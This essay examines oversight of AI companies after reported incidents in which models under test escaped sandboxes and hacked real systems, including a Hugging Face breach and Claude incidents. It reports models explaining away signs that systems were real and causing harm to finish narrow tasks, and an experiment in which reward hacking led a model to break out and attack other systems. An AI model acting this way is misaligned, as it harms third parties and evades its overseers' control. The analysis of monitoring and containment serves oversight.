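But the checks still depended on people, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness. An outsider could recheck a random sample of the dismissed warnings, much as the doctor at the hospital rereads letters.

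OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Less than a week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Together, these cases suggest a problem across the industry, though each company might have treated its own as isolated accidents.

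Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It knew that a wrong setting in an outside organisation's system, which left the internet accessible, had helped cause the incidents it reported in July. It was less sure why the models had carried on. It suspected that they had explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. On 31 August it described its investigation into the models' behaviour as "still ongoing" and planned an independent review with METR.

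Anthropic also tested whether cheating in training could produce such behaviour by training a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic changed the training and compared the results, which gives better evidence of a cause than a rising rate during training does. The comparison shows that rewarded cheating can lead to serious misbehaviour, but not that it explains the July incidents, which involved models Anthropic had trained with protections against cheating.

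The company did not wait for a full explanation before it resumed. Its conditions were mostly forms of containment:

- **Its own tests** resumed with stronger isolation for the riskiest ones and software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.
- **Outside tests** resumed once the company had asked partners to commit to practices such as blocking internet access by default, checking the sandbox beforehand and monitoring the model throughout.
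- **Training** mostly resumed with similar monitoring. Some of the riskiest environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand or the company could install an updated monitor.

Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved. This removes one of the conditions that OpenAI found behind the Hugging Face breach, and it should help even if the companies are wrong about the role of training.

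Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Such goals help a company decide what to build, but staff also need a rule about what to stop if there is another unexplained escape.

### What a hospital can decide for itself

An organisation that uses an AI system can decide who checks the system's work and who may switch it off, though it can't halt the developer's releases or inspect how the system was trained. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide this oversight into at least three layers. In the first, someone corrects individual outputs as they appear. In the second, people review many outputs together and change the system or how staff use it. In the third, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

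In their example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. Radiologists check the system's findings, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance. A compliance officer might use reports from patients to insist on retraining.

At the hospital with the sorting problem, the clerks who reread letters are the first layer and the doctor who checks a monthly sample is part of the second, but neither can suspend the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The hospital could avoid this by naming a safety officer who must approve continued use after a fixed number of unexplained misfilings. If the officer is away or undecided, staff should sort the letters by hand so that the system doesn't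 keep running by default.

### Speed and independence

The best argument for self-imposed oversight is that a company can act immediately and already has the evidence. OpenAI blocked its test the same day it connected the test to the Hugging Face breach, while NHTSA took more than a year to close its preliminary evaluation of Waymo. Only OpenAI had the transcripts, the training records and the main model, so nobody outside the company could have looked for the cause without its help.

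But access to evidence does not guarantee that a company will act on it. OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after its staff investigated the June alert. The people who decide whether an alarm is false may be the ones whose work a pause would delay. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors, which is one reason Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

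One proposed remedy is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies permanently. Wijk and colleagues arrived after the breach and saw what OpenAI had collected for them. An evaluator already there could read alerts as they came in, notice when different teams were dealing with the same symptom, and ask for records before anyone deleted them. The NRC bases inspectors at nuclear plants for similar reasons.

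Embedded evaluators could still become too close to the company, especially if it paid them or could end their access. They would also face an enormous amount of material, as the 70,000 messages show, and might have to rely on the company's own models to read it. They should therefore be able to choose which records to examine, run the models themselves and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. The company could remove details that would help an attacker, as long as the evaluators could say what kind of information was missing.

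Outside evaluators normally cannot stop an activity, but a company could give them a limited role in its own rules. For example, OpenAI could change its 30-minute rule so that an activity continues after a serious alarm only if both the staff on call and an outside evaluator agree that the alarm was false. Under that change, the test on 27 June would also have needed an outside evaluator's agreement to continue, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
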